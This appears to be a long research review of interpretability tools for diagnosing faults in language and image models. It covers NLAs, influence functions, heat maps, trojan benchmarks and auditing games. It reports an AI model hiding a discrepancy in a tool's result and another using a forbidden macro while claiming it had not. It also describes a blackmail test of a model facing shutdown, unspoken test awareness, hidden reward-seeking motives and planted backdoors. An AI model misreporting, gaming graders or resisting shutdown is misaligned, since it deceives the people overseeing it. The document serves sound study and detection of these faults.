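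Unexpectedly, the same latent came first for both faults. The words most closely associated with its direction included "outrage", "screaming" and "unacceptable", and the texts that activated it most were heated political arguments. Dupre la Tour and Mossing named it the "provocative" feature. Steering a separate, well-behaved model with it increased misalignment by 53 percent and undesirable validation by 40 percent, more than any other latent they tested. They don't specify whether these are percentage points, but a relative increase would make little sense for misalignment, because the model had shown none before steering.

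This is a good example of inspection suggesting something nobody had thought to test, since flattering a user and giving malicious advice don't look much alike. The steering results are also separate evidence from the attribution scores. They show that the latent can produce both faults in a healthy model, but not that it produced them in the faulty ones. Steering strongly towards incendiary language might raise both scores whatever the original cause. For the first model, everybody already knew that the root cause was the health data, and the latent is a step between that data and the bad answers.

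### Turning activations into text

An SAE can only describe an activation with the latents it has learned, and somebody still has to interpret them. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced a tool from Anthropic that writes ordinary sentences instead. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study:

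1. The **verbaliser** receives the activations **h** from one layer at one token (a word or part of a word) and writes a description z of up to about 500 tokens.
2. The **reconstructor** receives only the description and tries to reproduce the activations.

Training minimises the average squared distance between the original and the reconstruction:

loss = average of ‖**h** − reconstruction(z)‖²

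The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning. It writes several descriptions of the same activations and receives a higher reward for those that lead to better reconstructions. Training doesn't require anyone to supply the correct description, which nobody knows.

The first attempts produced nonsense, since the verbaliser had never received activations as input. The researchers therefore first trained both models on summaries of texts. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote these summaries after being asked to imagine what a language model would be attending to where each text stopped. After this stage, the descriptions accounted for 30 to 40 percent of the variation in the activations. Reinforcement learning raised that to between 60 and 80 percent.

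The objective rewards accurate reconstruction, and a description could achieve that without being true or even readable, for example if the two models developed a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the text's ordinary meaning.

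They also tested whether the descriptions matter to the model's behaviour. Claude Opus 4.6 had to finish a couplet that began with a man grabbing a carrot. Before the model had written any of the second line, the NLA description already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", edited the rest of the description to match, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and steered the model with the difference between the outputs. The model stopped rhyming with "rabbit" and mostly used "mouse" or "house", although the steering worked only about half the time and some of the lines were odd.

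The most serious weakness of NLAs is that they invent details. For the same couplet, the NLA text quoted a line about wearing a white jacket that wasn't in the prompt. For a passage on Korean history, it named a royal chronicle that the passage didn't mention. General themes were right more often than names or quotations, and claims repeated at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. The rate of false claims stayed roughly the same throughout training.

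Anyone can catch an invented quotation by comparing it with the prompt, but a statement about what the model was planning or suspected can't be checked that way. The verbaliser is also a capable language model, so it may infer things from an activation that the original model never used. SAEs perform much simpler calculations, so they are less able to make such inferences.

NLAs also take a lot of compute. Reinforcement learning for an NLA on the open model Gemma-3-27B took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors. Describing every token is impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens, so investigators have to choose which tokens to describe.

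### The tool that returned 492

Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic noticed in automated audits that the model sometimes misreported the results of its tools. In one test, a user gave it an arithmetic problem and asked it to run some code. The right answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 as the result and didn't mention the discrepancy.

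Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model describes how the researchers investigated this. They considered whether the model was misleading the user on purpose, because SAE latents related to deception were active in the transcript. They then computed an attribution graph, which uses gradients to estimate how earlier latents affect later ones and the output. The graph showed two competing routes. A latent for numbers ending in 92 was active on the tool's result and pushed the output towards 492. A latent for numbers ending in 91 had a stronger effect, and it was already active while the model was reading the question, before it called the tool. The model had apparently worked out the sum in advance and used its own answer instead of the tool's.

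The NLA text suggested the same thing. (The system card calls the tool an "activation oracle" because Anthropic hadn't yet published the method.) The text mentioned deception only from the point where the model gave the wrong report, and the deception latents became active after that report. On the token after "491", the NLA described the assistant as giving "a subtly wrong answer". The researchers also had the model continue the conversation in the user's place, and it wrote replies such as "hold on, are you sure the output is 491?"

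The explanation of where 491 came from has good independent support, because the attribution graph doesn't depend on a language model's description. Inspection also distinguished between two causes that looked alike from outside. The evidence about deception is less clear. The graph explains why the model wrote 491, but not why it failed to mention the conflict. Anthropic infers from labels for latents, NLA text and a few sampled replies that the model registered the discrepancy afterwards and associated its own report with deception.

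An outsider could test part of the explanation by giving the model a sum too hard for it to do without the tool. If the model then reported the tool's wrong answer, that would support the idea that it had relied on its own calculation earlier.

### Recognising a test without mentioning it

A model's ability to recognise tests was already a practical problem with Opus 4.6. According to Anthropic, outside testers at Apollo Research declined to give a formal assessment because the model speculated so much, and so openly, about being tested. When Anthropic weakened one direction in the model's activations that distinguished tests from ordinary conversations, misaligned behaviour in its audits became moderately more common. Written suspicion is easy to count, and NLAs might also detect suspicion that a model doesn't write down.

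In one of Anthropic's tests, researchers check whether the model blackmails an engineer named Kyle after it learns that he plans to shut it down and is having an affair. In one transcript, Opus 4.6 didn't blackmail him and wrote nothing about a test, but the NLA text for that transcript included the sentence "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured how often NLA descriptions refer to a test. They took 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript, generated an NLA description for each token, and used another model to judge whether any of the descriptions referred to a test. They counted a transcript if at least one did. On 10 of 16 evaluations, they counted more than 5 percent of transcripts, and in 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test in its responses. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders*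 (2026) reports rates of 16 percent for a test of destructive actions while coding, 26 percent for the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and less than 1 percent for real conversations on claude.ai.

Counting a transcript when at least one of its 50 descriptions refers to a test makes the rate very sensitive to mistakes. If 1 in 1,000 of the NLA's descriptions wrongly referred to a test, and the errors were independent, about 5 percent of transcripts would count by accident (1 − 0.999^50 ≈ 0.049). So the differences between conditions are more informative than any single rate.

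Nobody can observe directly whether the model suspects a test, so the researchers changed the conditions in ways that ought to affect it:

- Evaluations generally gave higher rates than real use. Among 50 internal coding transcripts, only 2 counted, and both were conversations about designing evaluations.
- Steering the model towards a direction associated with being tested raised the rate on all six evaluations they tried, and steering away lowered it.
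- Rewriting the prompts of 11 evaluations to make them more realistic lowered the rate or left it unchanged, although several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

These results are good evidence that the NLA text responds to something in the activations related to tests. They don't show that the model believes it is in a test 26 percent of the time, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say the measure isn't calibrated. On the blackmail evaluation, the measured rate was lower than the rate at which the model openly mentioned a test, probably because a sample of 50 random tokens can easily leave out the relevant passage in a long response.

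The figures for well-known benchmarks may also overstate how often the model suspects it is being evaluated. A description that referred to the "swebench task format" counted as awareness, but a model can recognise the style of a famous benchmark without representing that somebody is evaluating it.

An easier method is to ask the model afterwards whether the conversation was a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues object that the question would prompt the model to look for clues it hadn't used before, and that a deceptive model might lie. Both objections are reasonable, but the verbaliser may also draw extra inferences.

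NLA text has also suggested that a model was reasoning about rewards without saying so. During training, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview a programming task that prohibited macros. The model used one anyway and added a line to its script saying that it hadn't. The NLA text described this as a way to mislead a grader, which fits the behaviour well but is only the tool's interpretation.

A simpler experiment included a causal check. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number while the system prompt indicated a reward for even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and didn't mention the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA text and steered the model with the difference, odd answers became much more common. The edit didn't name any number, so the description had probably captured something about the reward that influenced the choice. However,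 the original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt and sampling, and didn't reproduce on the public version of the model.

### English questions and Russian answers

A hypothesis about training data is easier to check than one about what a model has inferred, because the developer can search the data. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Spanish, Arabic or another language. In one case, the model replied in Russian to a user who wrote in despair at three in the morning, drinking vodka while their mother slept in the next room.

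The NLA text referred to Russian at the word "next", several words before "vodka", the obvious clue. Soon afterwards, it described the message as broken English that had probably been translated from Russian. The researchers looked at five transcripts, each with a different language. In all five, the NLA text referred to the language of the eventual answer long before the model began to use it, and almost never referred to other foreign languages.

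The model seemed to infer the user's native language from very weak evidence. The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an answer mistakenly left in the original language. A model trained on such examples would learn to detect traces of the original language in the prompt and answer in that language. The researchers searched the training data and found examples of this kind.

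Other evidence supports several steps of the diagnosis. An SAE latent for Russia also became active at the word "next". When the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still answered in Russian, so vodka wasn't essential. Most importantly, the faulty examples existed, and reading them doesn't require trusting an NLA. The NLA text suggested that the model was treating the user as a Russian speaker, but it never mentioned bad training data, and people worked out the rest of the diagnosis. To confirm that the examples caused the behaviour, the developers would have to retrain the model without them and see whether it still switched languages.

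Fraser-Taliente and colleagues doubt they would have thought to ask the right question without the NLA. They may be right, but this doesn't show that inspection was necessary, because Karvonen and colleagues found that Claude models could often guess the cause from a description of the behaviour alone. Researchers have also tested NLAs on deliberately planted faults, which allows a fairer comparison with questioning.

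### From an output to its training examples

Searching the data worked because the researchers knew what to look for. Influence functions are meant to find the relevant training examples without a hypothesis. Like the datamodels of Ilyas and colleagues, they estimate what would happen if developers removed an example and retrained, but they do so from a single trained model. The influence of a training example z on a query z′ is

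I(z, z′) = ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here ∇L(z) and ∇L(z′) are the gradients of the loss on the training example and on the query, with respect to all the parameters. H, the Hessian, measures how the gradient of the average training loss changes as each parameter changes. The product H⁻¹∇L(z), divided by the number of training examples, estimates how the parameters would change if the example were removed from the training set. Multiplying this by ∇L(z′) estimates the resulting change in the loss on the query. A positive result means that the loss would increase without the example, so the example helped.

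For example, suppose a model has one parameter, θ, and gives θ as its answer to every question. Its loss is ½(θ − y)², where y is the correct answer. Its 100 training examples have an average answer of 3, so training sets θ to 3. One example has the answer 6, so its gradient is 3 − 6 = −3. A query with the correct answer 5 has a gradient of 3 − 5 = −2, and H is 1. The influence is (−2) × 1 × (−3) = 6, so removing the example should raise the loss on the query by 6/100 = 0.06. Retraining without the example raises it by 0.061.

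For a neural network with a billion parameters, H has 10^18 entries, so researchers have to approximate it. The crudest method leaves H out and compares the two gradients. Another, K-FAC, treats each layer separately and represents its part of H with two small tables. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, that means storing 2 million numbers instead of a trillion. The formula also assumes that training has reached a true minimum of the loss, which neural networks rarely do.

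In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested whether influence functions find the right examples anyway. They removed all the training sentences they could find with a particular property, such as reflexive pronouns ("the boy hurt himself"), and trained a second model without them. They kept only the test cases that the full model got right and the second model got wrong, since the removed sentences clearly mattered for those cases. If influence functions work, they should rank those sentences near the top.

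The share of relevant examples among the ten that influence functions ranked highest varied widely. It reached 86 percent for sentences like "there are few cars", but at most 30 percent for reflexive pronouns, where a keyword search scored 100 percent. For facts, such as which city is the capital of Poland, it was 35 percent at best. Many of the other examples were related less directly. For instance, "The boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn that "himself" goes with "boy". But for facts, about two-thirds of the top examples in one set of models contained only one of the two names in the fact, and some were fragments like "Buenos Aires, October 23." The models were small and trained on at most 5.6 billion tokens of text, so larger ones may behave differently.

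A debugger may not need every top-ranked example to look relevant, as long as removing them changes the behaviour. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) tested this by retraining in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*. They fine-tuned the open model OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, which made about 45 percent of its answers to unrelated questions misaligned. Then they removed a fifth of the examples and trained again, with 12 runs for each choice of which examples to remove. For comparison, they ranked the examples with WildGuard, a model that rates how harmful a text is.

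| Examples removed | Misaligned answers |
| --- | --- |
| None, or a random 20% | about 45% |
| 20% with the most influence | about 40% |
| 20% with the least influence | almost 55% |
| 20% rated most harmful | no significant change |
| 20% rated least harmful | about 47% |

All the examples contained bad advice, so a person reading them might have treated them as interchangeable. The influence scores distinguished between them, while the harmfulness ratings mostly didn't. But 40 percent of answers were still misaligned, so the effect is modest for someone trying to fix the model. The scores also worked best on the model that had produced them, so a developer can't simply reuse a ranking from another model.

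An influence function needs a particular output as its query, and often returns training examples that merely share that output's wording. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) replaced the loss on the query with the strength of a direction in the model's activations, such as an SAE latent or a direction for "evil", to estimate which training examples strengthened that concept. In retraining tests on four datasets that mixed good and bad examples, this worked at least as well as ordinary influence functions.

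The method took just as long, about 20 minutes for 1,000 examples. A much simpler method, which only measures how strongly each training example activates the direction, took 57 seconds and often did nearly as well. So a developer who has already identified a suspicious direction may be able to search a large dataset quickly.

Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* applies a similar idea to a fault that nobody had planted. The open model OLMo 2 7B had begun to comply with some harmful requests it previously refused during training on preferred and rejected answers. Goodfire used probes, simple classifiers that read activations, to identify the training examples responsible. When the researchers removed those examples and retrained the model, it complied significantly less often.

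## Do explanations help people find faults they did not suspect?

Goodfire's researchers had noticed the harmful compliance before they looked for its source. Supporters of explanation methods expect them to help earlier, while a developer still thinks her model is fine. A good example is the newsgroup classifier that told atheists from Christians by words in message headers, because its accuracy on held-out posts did not reveal the fault. Critics reply that explanations mostly confirm suspicions. They argue that a picture with the sky highlighted will alarm someone who already wonders whether the model relies on the background, but that others may overlook it.

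*Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (2025) makes a version of the supporters' case using audio. The researchers added coughs to the training recordings of a model that recognises emotions in speech, and the model learned to rely on them. An explanation method that scores each moment of a recording located the coughs with an average AUC of 0.92, meaning that a moment inside a cough outscored a moment outside it about 92 percent of the time. The paper concludes that if nobody had known about the coughs, the explanations "would effectively expose the problem". But that is a prediction about what people would notice, and the AUC only measures where the high scores fall. A model trained on the original recordings also gave the cough some importance.

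Researchers can test the claim by planting a fault in a model, so that they know what is wrong with it. They can then check whether an explanation points to the fault, whether it points to the same place in a model without the fault, and whether people who see the explanation notice the fault.

### Planted bugs in a bird classifier

In 2020, Adebayo and colleagues sorted bugs into data, model and test-time contamination. They tested 15 attribution methods, including LIME, KernelSHAP and Integrated Gradients, on planted bugs. Each method produces a heat map that shows which pixels received high scores.

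The first bug was the reliance on sky and bamboo. For 190 images, the researchers compared each heat map with an ideal one that marked the whole background and none of the animal. They measured how alike the two looked with the structural similarity index, which is 1 for identical images. Thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, and two scored below 0.08. The researchers also used a more forgiving ideal, which weighted the background by the scores the method gave it when there was no animal in the picture. All 15 methods then scored between 0.78 and 0.98, while random noise scored almost zero. One of the two methods that scored below 0.08 in the first comparison scored highest in the second, so a high score on the second measure may partly reflect a method producing the same heat map with and without the animal. Still, most of the methods clearly highlighted the background.

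The heat maps did much worse on wrong labels. The researchers flipped 10 percent of the training labels, then compared two heat maps for the same training image, one from a network that had learned the correct label and one from a network that had learned the wrong one. The similarity was between 0.73 and 0.99 for every method. This isn't very surprising, because a network that has learned to label a particular sparrow as a dog may still be relying on the pixels that show the sparrow. Influence functions did better in a small trial, where finding 50 mislabelled examples meant checking an average of 11 percent of the training set.

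For the model bug, the researchers reset a trained network's weights to random values, starting with the layer nearest the output. Several methods, including guided backpropagation, produced much the same heat map even with the higher layers reset. A developer whose server had loaded a damaged file could therefore see a heat map that looks sensible.

The last test used pictures of clothing as input to networks trained on other things. With plain gradients, the heat maps from a network trained on handwritten digits had a visual similarity of 0.70 to those from the correct network. But the pixel rankings from the two networks were almost uncorrelated, at about 0.001. Anyone who judged the maps by eye could easily have missed this.

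These results suggest that a heat map for the sparrow misclassified as a dog might reveal that the classifier relies on the background. The map would probably be little help in finding wrong labels, and it might hide a problem with the weights.

### Judging by the predictions

Adebayo and colleagues also recruited 54 people through a university mailing list. More than 80 percent of them had some experience of machine learning. The participants played the role of quality testers at a company that sells dog-breed classifiers. They saw photographs, the predicted breeds and heat maps from one of three methods: plain gradients, SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image) or Integrated Gradients. They then rated how ready the model was to sell on a scale from 1 to 5.

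One of the models was sound. The others had a reset final layer, were trained on randomly assigned labels, were given photographs of breeds that were not in their training data, or were trained on photographs with a different background for each breed, such as a canyon for beagles and snow for Great Pyrenees.

Participants rejected the model with random labels, giving it median ratings of 1, 2 and 1 for the three methods. The vast majority said they judged by the predictions, which named the wrong breeds. They rejected the model with the reset layer and the one given unfamiliar breeds for the same reason. A list of predictions would have been enough to reject all three models.

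The model that relied on backgrounds presumably named most breeds correctly, because the test photographs had the same backgrounds as the training ones. Its predictions therefore gave little sign of the fault. Its median ratings were 2 with gradients, 2 with SmoothGrad and 3 with Integrated Gradients, compared with 4, 4 and 3 for the sound model. Most participants said that the heat maps had not highlighted what they expected. Adebayo and colleagues emphasise that some people still recommended this model, but two of the three methods seem to have made people more suspicious of it. However, no group rated the models without heat maps, and a tester who sees every beagle in a canyon might become suspicious without any explanation.

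Adebayo and colleagues add that the predictions may have been unusually easy to judge because they were about dog breeds. People might rely more on heat maps when the images are X-rays they can't read themselves.

### A hospital tag that nobody mentioned

In the 2020 tests of heat maps, the researchers knew where to look. *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) describes an engineer who is given a model that detects arthritis in knee X-rays but isn't told that it relies on a tag added by the hospital.

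The researchers trained models on X-rays of hands, X-rays of knees and photographs of dogs. For each faulty model, they planted a signal in the images of one class: a tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. To check whether each model used the signal, they added it to images the model had placed in other classes. The answer had to switch to the linked class more than 85 percent of the time for a faulty model, and no more than 10 percent of the time for a sound one.

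They tested heat maps, influence functions and a method called TCAV, which measures how much a class depends on a concept chosen by the user. To test for a tag, the user has to think of it first and then collect images that contain it. A simple classifier finds a direction in the model's activations that separates these images from others, and TCAV measures whether moving in that direction makes the class more likely.

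When an image contained the tag, the heat maps highlighted it. On the hand X-rays, their similarity to an ideal map was between 0.65 and 0.81 for the tag, but between 0.13 and 0.21 for the blurred background. Similarity for the blurred background did not exceed 0.35 on any of the three datasets. Even a perfect heat map would only have highlighted the background, and the engineer would still have had to work out that the blur was the problem.

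The false alarms are just as serious. When the researchers gave tagged images to sound models, which ignored the tag, the heat maps still scored between 0.41 and 0.81 for similarity to the map that would have been correct for a faulty model. Of the four heat-map methods, guided backpropagation was the best at highlighting the tag in faulty models, but it was also the most likely to highlight it in sound ones.

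TCAV was less prone to false alarms. It detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, but was less reliable at detecting the blur. Its scores for ordinary medical concepts, such as the wrist, didn't reveal a fault. Influence functions returned tagged training images if the query image had a tag, so the engineer would have to choose a tagged image and notice what the results had in common.

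The researchers then showed explanations to 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before. They warned one group about possible spurious signals and didn't warn the other. Participants in a control condition saw only predictions. The table gives the median rating for each condition, where 5 means the participant would definitely recommend the model.

| Participants saw | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
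| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heat maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, no group's median rating fell below 3, and Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods worked. This seems slightly harsh. Heat maps and TCAV scores lowered the median rating of the faulty model from 4 to 3 and left the sound model at 4, so they did give people some useful information. But a neutral rating would probably not stop a hospital from using the model. The only group whose median favored rejection had been warned and could see a TCAV score for the signal in question.

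### Information that people can't see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* that explanations contain more information than these results suggest. They objected that the similarity scores are hard to interpret and can't be compared across different kinds of explanation. In a toy task with hearts and ovals, heat maps of pure noise scored 0.965 on the measure that rewards highlighting a known signal, and ideal heat maps scored 1.

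Their alternative replaces the human viewer with a classifier. For each planted signal (a small square, a stripe or noise over the whole image), they trained 100 faulty models and 100 sound ones. They then trained the classifier to tell the explanations of 70 faulty models from those of 70 sound ones, and tested it on the remaining 30 of each. The Explainer Divergence Score is the classifier's accuracy on this test, so 0.5 means the explanations contain no information it could use.

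Every method scored above 0.5 on both of Cardozo and colleagues' datasets of simple shapes. Heat maps scored between 0.72 and 0.83 on one dataset and at least 0.98 on the other. On the second dataset, the classifier was almost always right even when the image didn't contain the planted signal and belonged to an unrelated class. The researchers could see nothing in those heat maps that would show a person the model was faulty.

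This fits an odd result in the 2022 study by Adebayo and colleagues. They compared heat maps from faulty and sound models on images without the tag, to find out what an unsuspecting engineer would see. For three of the four methods, the similarity was only 0.32 to 0.42, roughly the range they describe as weak. The maps differed, but an engineer wouldn't know what the difference meant. Maps from two sound networks trained from different starting weights can also differ, which is why Cardozo and colleagues needed so many models.

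Their result counters the claim that explanations of a faulty model contain no trace of the fault when the signal is absent from the image. It doesn't address the objection about unsuspected faults, because the classifier was trained on 70 models with the same fault it had to detect. The engineer has one model and no examples of the fault. To produce 70 faulty models and 70 sound ones, she would already have to know about the tag. A fairer test would train the classifier on models that relied on squares and stripes, then check whether it could recognise models that relied on noise. If it could, developers might have a general detector for shortcuts.

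### What data scientists and laypeople notice

Professionals might do better with tools they use at work. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues gave 11 data scientists at a large technology company a dataset of incomes from the 1994 US census, a trained model and one of two tools. One tool was SHAP. The other displayed a generalised additive model, which is easy to plot because it adds up a separate curve for each input.

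The researchers had built in six common problems and asked a question about each. Any expression of confusion or suspicion counted as finding the problem, but participants found only 2.5 of the six on average. Ten of the 11 realised that a model trained on data from 1994 might not work today, and eight realised that 20 misclassified cases were too few to show how to improve it. They did much worse on the four defects planted in the data:

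- Four people noticed that high earners were suspiciously often 38. The researchers had changed the age of a tenth of them to 38, the average, as a careless programmer might do with missing values.
- Three noticed that two columns contained the same information about education.
- Three noticed that somebody had divided working hours into arbitrary bands.
- One noticed that "Federal Employee", "Federal Worker" and "Federal Govt." were the same category.

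In total, participants made 11 of a possible 44 discoveries. The spike at 38 was plainly visible in the plots, but one participant explained it away: "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." On average, participants rated their confidence that they understood the plots at 5.6 out of 7. The study had no group without tools, so it can't show whether the tools helped or hindered. It does show that people can fail to recognize a fault even when the anomaly is visible.

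In a follow-up survey of 197 people, the researchers showed about half of them plots with the labels rearranged so that the least important inputs appeared to be the most important. This group had less confidence in the model than the others, but they were no more likely to voice suspicions about it and were about as willing to deploy it. Only 18.3 percent of all participants rated the model as not ready.

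Showing people the complete model doesn't necessarily help either. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments in which 3,800 laypeople estimated New York apartment prices with help from a simple formula. Everyone saw the same predictions, but only some saw the formula. It used either two or eight facts about each apartment and added $350,000 for every bathroom.

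The last apartment in the first experiment had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the predicted price was much too high as a result. People who could see the formula corrected the prediction less than people who couldn't, even though the formula should have helped them work out why it was wrong. A second experiment, with prices a tenth as high, had the same result. The researchers suspected that the formula distracted people from the strange apartment, so in the fourth experiment they showed some participants a note pointing out unusual layouts. With the note, the difference between the groups essentially disappeared.

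The experiments show that more information about a model can make an error harder to notice. They had thousands of participants and a proper comparison group, which Kaur and colleagues lacked. But the participants were laypeople pricing apartments, not developers looking for bugs, who would have more time.

### Faults that no available image contains

A heat map needs an image to explain. If no image in the engineer's collection has the tag, no heat map can highlight it. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, built a benchmark around this problem. They planted 12 trojans, which are hidden associations between a trigger and a wrong answer, in a network that recognises 1,000 kinds of object:

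- Four triggers were small patches. A smiley face made the network answer "bullfrog" 95.8 percent of the time.
- Four were visual styles, such as the texture of elephant skin, which turned anything into ice cream.
- Four were ordinary objects. A fork in the picture made the network answer "cicada" 30.8 percent of the time.

They altered only 1 in 3,000 training images to plant a patch or a style. The network's accuracy on clean images fell by 2.9 percentage points.

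Casper and colleagues first made the task easy for 16 attribution methods by giving them images that contained the patches. Most did little better, if at all, than a program that simply marks the edges in a picture. The researchers then tested seven feature synthesis methods, which don't need such images. These methods start with a wrong answer, such as "bullfrog", and construct a patch or picture that makes the network give it. The researchers judged the results by how well they helped people identify the trigger. The method that did best on average adjusts the settings of an image generator so that its patches look more like real objects. The researchers found the synthesis methods more useful than the attribution methods, but with much room for improvement.

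This is probably the closest any of these tests comes to finding a fault without an example of it. But the synthesis tools were given the wrong answer that each trigger caused. Some triggers worked only on one kind of object, such as the green star that made the model label wallets as orangutans. For these, three of the seven tools were also given images of the object. A tester without such hints would have to try 1,000 possible answers, or 999,000 pairs of object and answer.

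A 2024 competition used the same benchmark and added four secret trojans, so competitors couldn't adjust their tools to known triggers. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes one entry, FEUD, which reconstructs a trigger, describes it in words and uses an image generator to make it easier to recognise.

### Studies from 2025 and 2026

Most of these experiments used image classifiers that are now old. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) argues that images are a poor test anyway, because people can recognise a dog and spot errors without understanding the model. They have less intuition about tables of data or time series, so they have to rely more on the explanation.

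*"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (Correll, Havens and Nourani, 2026) used tabular data and a model that predicted whether law graduates would pass the bar exam. The model's only rule was that Black men fail and everybody else passes. It was 93.7 percent accurate, slightly worse than predicting that everybody passes. Each of 83 participants judged eight candidates with the model's help. One group saw only the candidate's profile, the prediction and a note about where the model came from. A second group also saw accuracy statistics, and a third saw all of this plus charts and similar candidates. The added information was true, but none of it showed which facts the model used.

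The third group agreed with the model 82.6 percent of the time, compared with 69.5 percent in the other two. In the group with the least information, 12 of 28 people mentioned a problem with race or gender, a higher proportion than in the other groups. Nobody worked out the rule. The study shows that irrelevant detail can make people less suspicious of a very crude fault. It doesn't show that SHAP would have failed, because the researchers deliberately left out measures such as feature importance, which would have exposed the rule.

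Explanations written by language models can have a similar effect. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) found that the more an explanation convinced users that an answer was correct, the worse they became at detecting wrong answers. Users rated only 56.5 percent of the models' reasoning traces as helpful. They gave the highest ratings to explanations generated after the answer, independently of how the model had reached it. They trusted an answer less when they found its trace unhelpful, which helped them because most of those answers were wrong.

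*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes experiments, including one on huskies and wolves, that tested six attribution methods with 1,150 people. Participants studied a classifier's decisions and then tried to predict new ones. Those who had seen uninformative explanations did worse than those who had seen none, so developers can't assume that an uninformative heat map is harmless.

These studies extend the older findings to tables and written explanations. But they mostly measure how much people trust a model or how well they can predict its behavior, and none shows people reliably finding a fault they had no reason to suspect.

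### What separates the successes from the failures

The successes mostly involve something visible that a person can name. Message headers, snow and a hospital tag are easy to recognise once a method highlights them. A blur is harder to recognise, and so is a wrong label, because it doesn't appear in the image.

People also need to see examples that contain the fault. In *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging*, Idahl, Lyu and colleagues (2021) point out that most experiments guarantee this by showing only such examples. They trained a model on film reviews after removing every negative one that contained the word "movie". On test sentences with that word, its accuracy fell to 47.5 percent, about the same as guessing. Explanations of those sentences made the fault obvious, but fewer than 3.3 percent of sentences contained the word. Someone who looked at ten random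 explanations would have at most a 29 percent chance of seeing a relevant case (1 − 0.967^10). They would need to look at about 90 for a 95 percent chance, and might need to see several relevant cases to notice the pattern.

Software could do some of this looking. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) proposes searching many explanations for sounds that keep coming up. To test the idea, the researchers planted five shortcuts, such as wind in recordings of birds. The classifiers learned four of them but showed no sign of having learned the fifth, which linked dogs with clocks. Without checking which shortcuts the classifiers had learned, researchers running a benchmark would mark an explanation down for missing a fault that didn't exist.

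When a heat map highlights the tag, the engineer needs to know how often it would also do so for a sound model. Suppose 10 percent of models rely on the tag, and a method highlights it in 90 percent of those and in 60 percent of sound ones. By Bayes' rule, a highlighted tag raises the probability that her model is faulty only from 10 to 14 percent. Comparing her model with a sound one would help, but she could train one only if she already knew to remove the tags. Covering the tag and checking whether the answer changes takes much less work.

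She will do that only if she finds the tag suspicious, and many experiments tell participants in advance what to suspect. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) asks people to remove spurious concepts from image classifiers. Its instructions explain what a spurious concept is, give wolves and snow as an example, and tell participants to mark anything that isn't the object itself. This can measure how well people remove a kind of fault that has been described to them, but not whether they would have thought to look for it.

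*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) suggests planning experiments by first finding out what people can do without explanations. Its analysis of an earlier study found that explanations could add almost nothing to participants' existing ability to judge whether reviews were positive or negative. To study unsuspected faults, researchers would first give developers a faulty model and its data for an afternoon, without explanations and without telling them that anything was wrong.

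## Does inspection find more than questioning does in language models?

Researchers use auditing games to compare ways of investigating a model. They train a model organism, a model with a fault they planted, and give it to investigators who don't know what the fault is. Some investigators get only a chat window, while others also get tools that read activations or search the training data. Because the researchers know the fault, they can count how often investigators find it with each set of tools. The investigators can be people or auditing agents, which can repeat the same game hundreds of times.

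So far, tools that read activations have sometimes done better than plain conversation but usually worse than well-designed questioning. They have helped most when the fault left a strong trace in the activations or when investigators could ask only a few questions. Methods that change a model's activations or parameters to see how its behavior changes have had more promising results, though on narrower tests.

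### A hidden motive and where it came from

In the best-known auditing game, from 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a model to do whatever it expected to score well with a reward model, the system that grades its answers during training. Four teams of people investigated the model without knowing this. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them found the hidden motive.

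Access to the training data seems to have mattered more to that result than inspection did. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who introduced natural language autoencoders (NLAs), write that earlier successes at this task relied crucially on such access. When researchers later replaced the teams with auditing agents, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) helped only if they had trained it on the same data as the faulty model. The SAE may have worked mainly as a complicated way to search for incriminating documents.

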